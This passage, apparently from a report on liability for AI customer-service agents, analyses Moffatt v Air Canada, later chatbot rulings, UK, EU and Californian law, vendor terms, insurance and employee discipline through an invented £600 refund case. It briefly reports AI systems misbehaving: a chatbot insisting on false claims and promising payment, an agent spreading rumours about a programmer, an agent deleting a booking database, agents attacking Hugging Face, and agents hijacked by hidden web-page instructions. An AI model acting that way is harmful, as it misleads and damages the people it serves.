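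Vendors' figures need more care. PolyAI's *The State of Customer Conversations* (2026) reports that 65.5% of customers say they have "lost it" on a call, by swearing or hanging up. PolyAI sells AI voice agents and uses this anger to argue that firms should handle every call better. The figure covers calls in general, so it can't show whether AI agents make customers angrier or calmer.

A firm's claims about its own system can also be wrong. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because its new AI voice bot was reducing the number of calls. But staff told their union that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. Information Age reported that after a dispute before Australia's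 workplace tribunal, the bank dropped the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant. If the staff were right, they had been doing work that the bank said the bot had removed.

### What the bank's support worker can see, say and change

In the £600 refund case, what the support worker sees depends on the software. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how three products hand over a case. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of these features checks whether the person taking over has understood the case. A conversation history also shows her only what the agent told the customer, which may not be why the agent refused.

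If a support worker's screen shows only "declined", she can't tell the customer why. She can say she doesn't know, like the American loan officer, or make up a reason, like the German consultants. Repeating the bank's general policy is safer for her, but the customer will learn nothing from it.

The support worker can't change the refusal, but she is unusually well placed to prevent the mistake because, in the invented case, she speaks to the customer before the reviewer confirms the refusal. Suppose the customer mentions that the payment followed a call from someone pretending to be the bank, which the agent didn't know. Stopping the refusal at this point would take almost no effort. But unless the bank has given her a way to send that detail to the reviewer, the reviewer will confirm the refusal in under a minute without it.

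When the audit later finds 400 similar refusals, someone has to contact those customers. If each one takes half an hour, including notes, that is 200 hours, or nearly six weeks for one person working 35 hours a week. At £15 an hour, the work costs the bank £3,000, about 1% of the £240,000 redress. The bank may hardly notice the cost, but the employee would spend those weeks calling people who have good reason to be angry, some of whom will remember the explanation she gave them the first time.

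Other repair work happens before anyone complains. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that workers quietly correct many of an AI system's errors, and that the system then gets the credit for being reliable.

### Somebody has to explain

Arguably, all this is part of a support worker's job. A customer whom an agent has refused needs someone to talk to, and that person will rarely have made the decision. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that 87% considered it essential to be able to reach a person when a company uses generative AI for customer service, and that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

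According to *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG go further and advise firms to name an accountable human for every decision, because courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. They also say that responsibility should remain shared with the developers and the firm. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility.

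A firm needs support staff who can explain an agent's decisions. Without them, a customer who got a phone call from a fake bank would have only a refusal letter and nobody to tell about the call. Explaining a decision is a different job from defending it, and staff can explain it honestly only if they know the reason and can admit when they don't.

A support worker needs a reason she can repeat to a customer. Lee and colleagues suggest including what would have changed the outcome, as finance workers did when the researchers asked them to design explanations. The FCA tested four ways of explaining algorithm-assisted credit decisions and found that the method made a significant difference to how well people noticed errors. In fraud cases, the bank should also limit what it reveals, because a precise account of why a claim failed shows a fraudster how to write the next one.

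It is harder to say whether she should also be able to overturn the refusal. HIIG, a German research institute that studied how front-desk staff work with automated credit models, concluded that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. But the German bank's managers brought in AI partly because they thought it would be more consistent and objective than their consultants. If any support worker could pay a £600 claim, a fraudster would keep calling until someone gave in, and polite or confident customers might do better than others with the same case.

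A bank could instead let the support worker pause a refusal and send it back, with the new information, to a reviewer who has time to read it. That would have been enough in the invented case. It would also cost less than giving her the power to pay, though customers might wait longer for an answer.

Her targets would also have to change. If the bank expects a call to take eight minutes, and a call with an upset customer whom the agent has already failed takes 50% longer, as on Taobao, she needs twelve minutes. An eight-minute target would give her a reason to end the call before the customer mentioned the fake bank.

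The support worker should also hear what happened to the cases she passed on. The seed sorters got better at explaining because the same managers kept telling them what was missing. Customers won't do that for her, but the bank could send her the decision whenever the ombudsman overturns a refusal she explained.

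## Is the firm liable to the person its agent wronged?

An honest explanation doesn't give the customer their money back. If the firm refuses to pay, the customer needs a legal claim against somebody, and the agent has no money and no standing in court. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal ruled on this kind of claim against an airline. The dispute was over less than C$900, but lawyers in other countries still cite the ruling.

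### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because a close relative has died. Its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket date. Moffatt bought full-price return tickets and applied on 17 November. Air Canada refused, because its actual policy excluded applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

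In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, in which a careless false statement causes loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Read literally, that argument would also have excused the airline for information from its human staff. Rivers took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

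The link to the correct page didn't help the airline, which never explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot or check one against the other. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His arithmetic contains two C$10 slips, both in the airline's favour. On his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The case is a weak precedent because small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so a better-prepared firm might have had a defence. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation*, the chatbot predated generative AI, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. The decision therefore gives little guidance on how much care a firm must take with a system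 whose answers nobody can list in advance.

The basic idea is much older than chatbots. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary on the case, cites an American precedent in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had issued.

### Rulings since Moffatt

German courts have gone further with false statements that AI systems make in public. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for its false claim that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In May 2026 a Munich court ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, after one wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections that search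 engines have for other people's content (LG München I, 2026). It also rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's point about the link.

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A chatbot gave a user named Liang false information, insisted it was correct, and offered to pay 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) if it was wrong. It also suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay*, the court held that an AI cannot make legally recognised expressions of intent, so the chatbot's promise wasn't a binding offer. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination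 case* adds that Chinese courts hold providers liable for inaccurate answers only when they are at fault.

The Hangzhou and Canadian decisions conflict less than they appear to. Rivers compensated Moffatt for relying on careless information about the airline's own fares; he did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract with Moffatt. The chatbot Liang used was answering a general question, and Liang asked the court to enforce its promise as well as award compensation for the false information. A firm whose bot tells customers about the firm's own products is closer to Air Canada's position.

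In 2025, a Florida federal court let several claims proceed against Character Technologies over the death of a 14-year-old who had used its chatbot. The court did not decide whether the company was liable, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. All these cases concern what a chatbot told or showed people. When an agent refuses a claim or moves money, the customer has to rely on more general legal doctrines.

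### Contract

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final legal statement on liability for unintended AI harms on 7 July 2026. The statement doesn't bind courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). Its main conclusion, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), is that English law can generally deal with these harms without a new regime for AI. An AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable, so courts must allocate responsibility among the people and companies that build, deploy and use it.

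For most customers the simplest claim is in contract. If a bank has agreed to refund certain payments and doesn't, it has broken the contract, whether an employee or an AI agent refused the refund or a letter was never sent. The customer usually doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless.

Some contractual promises are weaker. A firm that sells a service to a British consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill, which doesn't guarantee a good result. If an AI agent gives poor investment advice, the customer may have to show that the firm produced it carelessly.

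The firm's contract with its vendor doesn't reduce what it owes the customer. A clause making the vendor responsible for all errors can help the firm recover money later, but Competition Policy International reports that such clauses don't bind consumers or regulators.

### Negligence

A person without a contract, or with a contract that doesn't cover the loss, may sue for negligence. They must show that the defendant broke a duty of care it owed them and that this caused a foreseeable loss. English courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, rather than injury or property damage, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Many agent errors cost people only money, so this restriction matters more here than for driverless cars.

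A court looking for carelessness examines human choices, such as buying an unsuitable agent, skipping tests or never checking a sample of the agent's refusals. The claimant must then show that the loss wouldn't have happened "but for" that carelessness. This can be hard when nobody can reconstruct how the agent would have behaved with better testing.

The UKJT's final statement discusses a partial solution, which English courts have used mostly in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases. Where several careless parties contributed to one harm, it can be enough that each made a material contribution. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) repeats the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and the other with an AI system, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river. Together they push the pollution over a threshold that neither would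 have crossed alone. The principle might help a customer harmed when a vendor and a bank were both careless, but not a customer who can't show that anyone was careless.

A firm might also argue that it didn't cause the harm because its autonomous agent made the decision. Similarly, a knife's manufacturer is usually not liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the sale and the injury. According to Freshfields, however, the UKJT considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

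The words "of that kind" are important, because wrong refusals in general are foreseeable even when a particular one isn't.

The UKJT says that developers as well as deployers can be liable. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But a company that builds a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability than one that builds a narrow product from it, because the model's builder can foresee fewer of the uses. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the application developers and deployers between the model's builder and the injured person as a "squeezed middle".

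### Negligent misstatement

There is still little English law on false statements by chatbots. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, found only one decision, Moffatt, directly on whether a chatbot provider owes a duty of care for such statements. Wong expects English courts to apply the test they use for human advisers, and thinks the hardest part will be defining what the provider took responsibility for. If a firm markets its bot as an "intelligent assistant", customers could argue that the firm promised roughly the service a human assistant would give.

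The UKJT thinks a firm can be responsible for a bot's statements if it presents the bot as speaking on its behalf. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a court would probably treat a chatbot on a business's own website this way. The carelessness would then be in the bot's design, testing and deployment, not in the false statement.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin advise firms to tell users that the chatbot is an AI, that it may be wrong and that its views aren't the firm's. Such a warning makes sense on a general search tool but is less convincing on a refunds page where the bot has replaced the staff and is the only way to get an answer. Wong similarly argues that it would be odd if a human adviser could sell detailed legal advice and escape all responsibility with a general disclaimer.

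### Vicarious and non-delegable liability

Suppose a bank employee carelessly overlooks a customer's police report while handling a claim. If that carelessness is a legal wrong, the bank is vicariously liable for it, even if it trained and supervised the employee perfectly. The customer doesn't have to prove that the bank itself was at fault.

If an AI agent overlooks the same report, the doctrine doesn't apply, because an employer can be vicariously liable only for a wrong that another legal person committed, and an AI system isn't one. Calling the system an "agent" doesn't change this. Adrian McCullagh argues that "AI agent" is a technological label, because a system without legal personality can't agree to act for anyone or bear responsibility (Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026).

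So a customer who sues for negligence could be worse off after the firm replaces an employee with an agent. Instead of proving that the employee was careless, the customer must prove that the firm was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent, and the firm holds most of the evidence. Freshfields quotes the UKJT as concluding that where nobody was at fault and no contract applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the customer bears it.

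The firm is still vicariously liable for employees who use AI negligently, including a reviewer who approves a refusal without opening the file. A human approval step that the firm added for safety can therefore make the firm easier to sue. It also gives the customer's lawyer a reason to focus the case on the reviewer's conduct, even though the aim is to make the employer pay.

There are also a few "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation cannot hand to anyone else. The leading English case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a pupil who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that a school could owe such a duty and be liable for a contractor's negligence. The UKJT applies the idea to a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust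 can't avoid liability by blaming the developer.

Hospitals, schools and prisons are typical examples, because the people in their care are vulnerable and have little control over how the institution looks after them. A bank handling an ordinary payment dispute probably owes no such duty. It is also unclear how far the rule applies when neither the hospital nor the developer was careless, because liability in *Woodland* required somebody to have been negligent.

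### California and the European Union

California has dealt with Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes one defence but creates no new claim, so a Californian customer still has to prove a breach of contract, negligence or some other wrong. The firm can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the loss or that nobody could have foreseen it. In practice this is close to the UKJT's position. The main difference is that English law is less certain, because a firm there could still try the removed defence in court, though it would probably lose.

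The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes larger changes but covers different harms. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect once the claimant has shown that one is likely.

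Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume, which gives some support for this approach. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for their work, so it doesn't cover a wrongly refused refund. It also compensates only individuals, so a company like PocketOS, whose booking database an AI coding agent deleted, couldn't rely on it. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim.

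Liability under the directive also falls mainly on the manufacturer. The deployer counts as the manufacturer only in some cases, such as when it sells the software under its own name or substantially modifies it.

The new directive does not bind the UK. UK strict product liability, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably covers AI only when it is built into a physical product such as a household appliance. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but dropped it.

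### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Researchers at Harvard think these rules will fail when nobody can find the agent's owner. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether a person answers for them. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, and the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) describe four classes:

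| Class | Danger | Identifiable owner? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | AI that helps prioritise emergency patients |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

The legal proposals appear in a forthcoming paper by Seán Boddy and colleagues, with an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). Agents with owners would have a "digital collar" that identifies the responsible person and what the agent can do. Agents without owners could incorporate, and would need assets or insurance to use the open internet. Boddy and colleagues expect some ownerless agents to choose this to get access.

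Identifying each agent's owner, as a collar does for a dog, is the more practical idea. A bank or shop could refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't identify its owner, and a victim would know whom to sue. This helps with the fox in the table, an agent whose owner is unknown but which somebody presumably set running.

The classification adds little for agents inside firms, though. A bank's refund agent has an obvious owner, so it is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, and the customer sues the bank in either case. Weinstock says that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so the same software could also move between those two classes whenever the bank edits its permissions.

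The most prominent example of a wolf, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, doesn't quite fit either. Farrar offers it as a version of the wolf scenario, but the agents are now publicly known to have come from OpenAI, so they were closer to a pit bull that had escaped from a known owner.

Incorporation could let a firm put its refund agent into a company with very little money and tell ordinary customers to sue that company, which would revive the argument that Rivers rejected. Requiring assets or insurance would prevent this only if the amounts were large enough to cover the losses when an agent repeats one mistake across thousands of accounts.

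English animal law also has a more useful rule, which the four classes leave out. Under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for the harm it does even if they weren't careless. For an ordinary pet, liability can depend on whether the keeper knew about its dangerous habits. If a similar rule applied to AI, a firm that knew its agent sometimes invents policies would pay for the harm when the agent invented one, however carefully the firm had tested it. That would close the gap that vicarious liability leaves, but it would also make firms pay for errors they couldn't reasonably have prevented, and some would stop using agents that make fewer mistakes than their staff.

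*Acting with AI* (2026) starts from human conduct instead of animals. It uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on shared plans to explain why control, authorisation, reliance and foreseeability should decide who is liable. These factors are better suited to a refund dispute, which depends on which instructions the bank gave and what the customer relied on.

### When the customer's own agent buys the wrong thing

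Customers use agents too. Suppose someone tells a shopping agent to buy running shoes for no more than £80, and it buys a pair for £180.

The customer probably has a contract with the shop. The UKJT's statement does not cover how AI systems form contracts, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, but a Singapore case suggests the answer. In 2017 trading software on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine sold currency at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the exchange had broken its contract by reversing them. The trades were valid unless the programmers had known, when they wrote the software, that it would exploit another party's mistake. A shop that sells shoes at its listed price has even less reason to suspect a mistake. But the Singapore software followed fixed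 rules, so the case doesn't settle what happens with an agent that works out its own approach.

Whether the customer gets the £180 back can depend on whether the payment was authorised. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove that consent, and a record that someone used the right card details isn't necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and for most online purchases the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. If the payment was authorised, these rules give the customer nothing.

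The customer would say they consented only to £80. The bank would reply that the customer gave the agent the means to pay, and that the agent used them correctly. The bank has the better argument if all it could see was a valid payment, but the customer does if the £80 limit was set in the bank's app and the bank still let the payment through.

American rules are harsher on the customer. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then overspends is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that the same rule applies to an AI agent, or that the agent is only a tool and the customer made the payment.

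The customer has a stronger case if criminals hijack the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page, because the customer did not consent to the purchase in any ordinary sense. But the agent may still have used genuine credentials, and the bank may argue that the customer was careless to trust the agent.

A chargeback may not help with the shoes. In a chargeback, the customer's bank uses the card networks' rules to reclaim the money from the shop's bank, which normally takes it from the shop. The accepted reasons include fraud, missing goods and goods that don't match their description, but here the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. In fraud cases, the loss usually moves from the shop to the customer's bank if the shop used the extra identity check that banks offer for online payments.

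The customer's best remedy is the right to cancel. UK consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days and return the goods, so they may lose only the postage. This right doesn't cover airline tickets, hotel bookings for fixed dates or personalised goods, so the customer would probably bear the loss from a mistake with one of these.

An agent may need the shop's authorisation as well as the customer's. In March 2026 an American federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging into users' Amazon accounts, Competition Policy International reports. The users had given permission, but Amazon hadn't. Perplexity appealed. The ruling concerns access to the site, so it doesn't determine who pays for a bad purchase, but it means a shop may be able to turn away agents it hasn't authorised. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, thinks ordinary software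 design already gives some protection of this kind. For example, a shop's server could require the customer to confirm any unusual order.

### The £600 refund

In the invented bank case, the customer's claim depends first on how the money left the account. If a thief made the payment, it was unauthorised, and the bank had to refund the £600 almost immediately.

A customer tricked into sending money by a caller pretending to be the bank has still authorised the payment, so the general law gives little help. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank has no general duty to refuse a payment that its customer has clearly authorised. Since October 2024, however, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams who paid by domestic bank transfer, usually within five business days. A bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a grossly negligent customer, unless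 the customer was vulnerable.

Under either rule the bank owes the money whether or not anyone was careless, so it can't defend itself by showing that it bought a good agent or that a reviewer approved the refusal. The problem with vicarious liability therefore doesn't affect the £600, but it could affect any further loss, such as a fee for paying rent late. The customer might recover that loss as damages for breach of contract if the bank could have foreseen it. Asking the ombudsman for it would be cheaper than suing.

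The support worker could make the bank's position worse by inventing a reason for the refusal, as the German loan consultants did. If the customer believes her and misses a deadline for claiming elsewhere, vicarious liability applies in the ordinary way, because a human employee made the false statement. The customer may find it easier to sue over her explanation than over the agent's mistake.

A claim against the vendor would be much harder, because the customer has no contract with it and lost only money, and the vendor never took on responsibility for their account. The 400 customers in the audit are in the same position. Each has a separate claim against the bank, so the bank owes the £240,000, even if it can later recover some of that from the vendor or an employee.

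## Can the firm pass the loss to its vendor, its insurer or its employee?

Once the bank in the invented case has paid its 400 customers the £240,000, it can try to pass some of the cost to the vendor that built the agent, to its insurer if it has a policy, or to the reviewer who approved the refusals.

### What vendors accept responsibility for

Standard business terms leave most of the responsibility with the firm that deploys the agent. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026), customers that use OpenAI's own agents, called dots, decide what access and authority to give them and are responsible for what the agents do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave customers to judge whether the model's outputs suit their purpose.

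All three companies offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal bill and damages, but only for intellectual property claims. The vendor might pay if an agent's letter copied copyrighted text, but not if the letter wrongly refused a refund.

| Vendor | Who is responsible for results | What the indemnity covers | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The customer, for its agents' actions | Intellectual property claims | The customer must provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences |
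| Anthropic | The customer, for deciding whether outputs suit its use | Intellectual property claims | The customer decides where human review is appropriate |
| Google Cloud | The customer "solely", for its agents' actions | Intellectual property claims; the cover for generated content leaves out agents' actions | The customer must supervise agents in live use |

Sierra sells customer service agents, so its terms are closer to the bank's situation. They cover a product called Horizon, which is unrelated to the Post Office system of the same name. The customer acknowledges that Horizon's agents may make decisions and act in its systems without a person reviewing each action. Between Sierra and the customer, anything an agent does within the customer's configuration counts as authorised, and any offer it makes to the public counts as the customer's own. A firm in Air Canada's position therefore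 couldn't tell Sierra that the chatbot's promise wasn't the airline's. It could still argue that the agent had departed from its configuration, or that Sierra's platform hadn't worked as the contract required.

Google is stricter about human checks in some fields. Trained compliance staff must investigate and evaluate the output of its anti-money-laundering AI. Its generative AI policy requires human supervision of automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as finance and employment, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Google Cloud's rules for customers include that policy. According to another ConductAtlas summary, customers must defend Google against lawsuits that result from their breaking those rules, and since October 2026 this has included breaches involving AI agents.

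A bank that removed its reviewers to save money might have to pay Google's lawyers as well as its own, if a refused refund is serious enough to fall under the policy.

### The £100,000 cap

Vendors also limit how much a customer can recover. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the problem. ConductAtlas reports the same limit in the version dated January 2026. Anthropic uses the same twelve-month formula, and both companies exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It accepts no liability for beta features, so a firm that tests a beta agent on real customers bears the risk itself.

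The bank pays its vendor £100,000 a year. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the bank can recover at most £100,000 of the £240,000 cost, so it bears at least £140,000, or 58%. If the agent had refused 4,000 customers instead of 400, the redress would be £2.4 million and the cap would still be £100,000. Because the cap depends on the vendor's price, the bank bears the full cost of any repeated mistakes after the cap is reached.

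Even the £100,000 is optimistic, because the bank first has to show that the vendor broke the contract. OpenAI promises that its services will work broadly as its documentation describes, but doesn't promise accurate answers. Anthropic provides its services "as is". A salesperson's claims probably won't help either. Under the general terms that Google (2026) filed with a British government marketplace, neither side can rely on statements made outside the contract, even if they were made carelessly.

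The vendor also has a good argument that the bank lost less than the £240,000 it refunded. The bank owed customers that money anyway and would have paid it sooner if the agent had worked properly. On this view, the agent's mistake cost the bank only the extra expenses. If these were £12,000 in interest, £3,000 in staff time to contact the customers, and £13,000 in fees for 20 cases that reached the ombudsman, the bank's claim would be worth £28,000, well below the cap.

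The cap matters more when the agent makes the opposite mistake and pays fraudulent claims. If it pays 400 of them at £600 each and nobody can trace the fraudsters, the bank really has lost £240,000 and can pass on at most £100,000.

English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms. But a British customer on Anthropic's standard terms agrees to Irish law and a single arbitrator in Dublin, so an English court would not normally decide whether the limit is reasonable.

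A firm can sometimes recover money from a vendor under legislation instead. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, someone who has paid for harm can claim a share from anyone else legally liable to the victim for the same harm. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect an NHS trust to consider such a claim against the developer of a faulty diagnostic tool, unless the trust's contract with the developer prevents it. The bank has a weaker case, because its customers probably have no claim of their own against the vendor.

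A large bank can negotiate a higher liability cap or a promise about error rates. Small firms usually click to accept the standard terms, and they are less able to absorb the loss.

### Insurance

Many older policies don't mention AI. A professional indemnity policy that covers a firm's careless mistakes and doesn't exclude AI may cover a mistake made through an AI system. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some have been removing it.

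Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injury, damaged property and harms such as defamation. Those policies would rarely have paid for a wrong refund decision. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. This exclusion is much more serious for a bank than Verisk's because it removes claims connected with almost any use of AI by the insured firm.

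Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays damages and legal costs when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, but not for a single wrong answer. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

That condition could leave the bank without a payout. Suppose its agent refused 8,000 claims and 400 of the refusals were wrong, so it was right 95% of the time. If it also scored 95% when the insurer first tested it, its performance has not fallen. The bank expected some errors and must pay for them itself.

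Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. The vendor promises a certain accuracy, and Munich Re covers the cost if the system falls short. This can give a firm more than the vendor's standard terms do, but only if the vendor is willing to make a measurable promise. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, offers insurance for agents that have passed an audit against the company's own safety standard.

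Ordinary features of insurance may matter as much as the AI wording. For example, insurers generally don't pay debts the firm already owed, so the bank may have trouble claiming for the refunds themselves, as it would with the vendor.

The second is the excess, the part of each claim that the firm pays itself. With an excess of £10,000 per claim, the insurer would pay nothing on 400 separate claims of £600. If the policy lets the bank treat them as one claim, it could recover up to £230,000.

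In 2003 the House of Lords decided whether TSB companies could combine claims under their insurance policy after paying more than £125 million to about 22,000 customers over badly sold pensions. No customer's claim exceeded £35,000, and the policy's excess was £1 million per claim. The companies argued that their failure to train and supervise sales staff linked all the claims, but the Lords held that the policy did not allow them to be combined. Errors by one AI agent applying one faulty rule look more closely connected than sales by many different people, so a bank might do better today, though the result would still depend on a few words in the policy.

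### Can the employer bill the reviewer?

English law gives an employer a claim against a careless employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The father won damages from the company, which was vicariously liable for the son's driving. The company's insurer paid, then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the son had broken an implied term in his contract that he would take reasonable care, so he had to repay the money.

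Employers and insurers rarely use this right. The decision alarmed unions and the government, and insurers agreed among themselves not to pursue employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Most employees couldn't pay. A reviewer earning £28,000 a year would need more than eight years' gross pay to cover £240,000, and the lawsuit would probably frighten the bank's other reviewers into resigning.

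The employer's own fault also weakens its claim against the employee. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a patient died after an inexperienced hospital doctor gave an anaesthetic wrongly. The Court of Appeal refused to make the doctor cover the hospital board's whole liability, because the board had left the doctor to do the work without proper supervision. A bank that allowed its reviewer 42 seconds per refusal would face the same objection.

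The bank also cannot simply take the money from the reviewer's wages. British law generally forbids deductions unless legislation or the contract allows them, or the worker has agreed in writing beforehand. This protection is limited because an employer can put a deduction clause in the contract, and few applicants will refuse to sign it.

By contrast, section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to cover employees' necessary losses from doing their job or obeying the employer's directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. Employees can't waive this right. If a customer sued a Californian reviewer personally for following the bank's workflow, the bank would normally have to pay the reviewer's legal costs and any damages. The protection doesn't cover all carelessness, because another section makes employees liable to their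 employer for a "culpable degree of negligence".

### Discipline and dismissal

An employer is much more likely to discipline a worker than to sue one. In a survey by IBM, which sells AI systems, 43% of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong (Canadian HR Reporter, *‘It was the AI, not me’*, 2026). Of the heads of human resources IBM surveyed, 41% thought many employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI.

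Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, told the magazine that being blamed is not the same as being unfairly disciplined. She thinks employers should treat AI like any other work tool. If an employee had training and a clear policy but sent a client a false AI answer without checking it, discipline is appropriate. The case is different for an employee who followed the policy, checked the information and still missed the error.

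Lapointe's distinction helps reviewers less when their daily targets leave no time for checking. In that case, an employer that punishes a reviewer for breaking the policy is also punishing them for meeting the target.

A British tribunal hearing an unfair dismissal claim can take this into account. It asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty of misconduct, had reasonable grounds for that belief and had investigated properly, and whether dismissal was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. For a reversed decision, a proper investigation would cover what the agent recommended, what was on the reviewer's screen, how long the reviewer had, and what other reviewers did with similar cases. If every reviewer approved such refusals and managers praised their speed, dismissing one of them after the ombudsman's ruling would be hard to defend.

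Most British employees can claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job, a period that falls to six months on 1 January 2027. Before a reviewer reaches that point, a firm can dismiss them with much less legal risk. The legal test also gives employers considerable latitude, since a tribunal doesn't ask whether it would have dismissed the person itself.

Workers may be more willing to challenge AI when human resources has a say in how the firm uses it. In IBM's survey, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI where the head of human resources shared responsibility for which decisions stayed with humans, compared with 43% where that person only advised. Firms that involve human resources this way may simply be better employers, so the survey doesn't show that copying the arrangement would produce the same result.

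### The Post Office Horizon case

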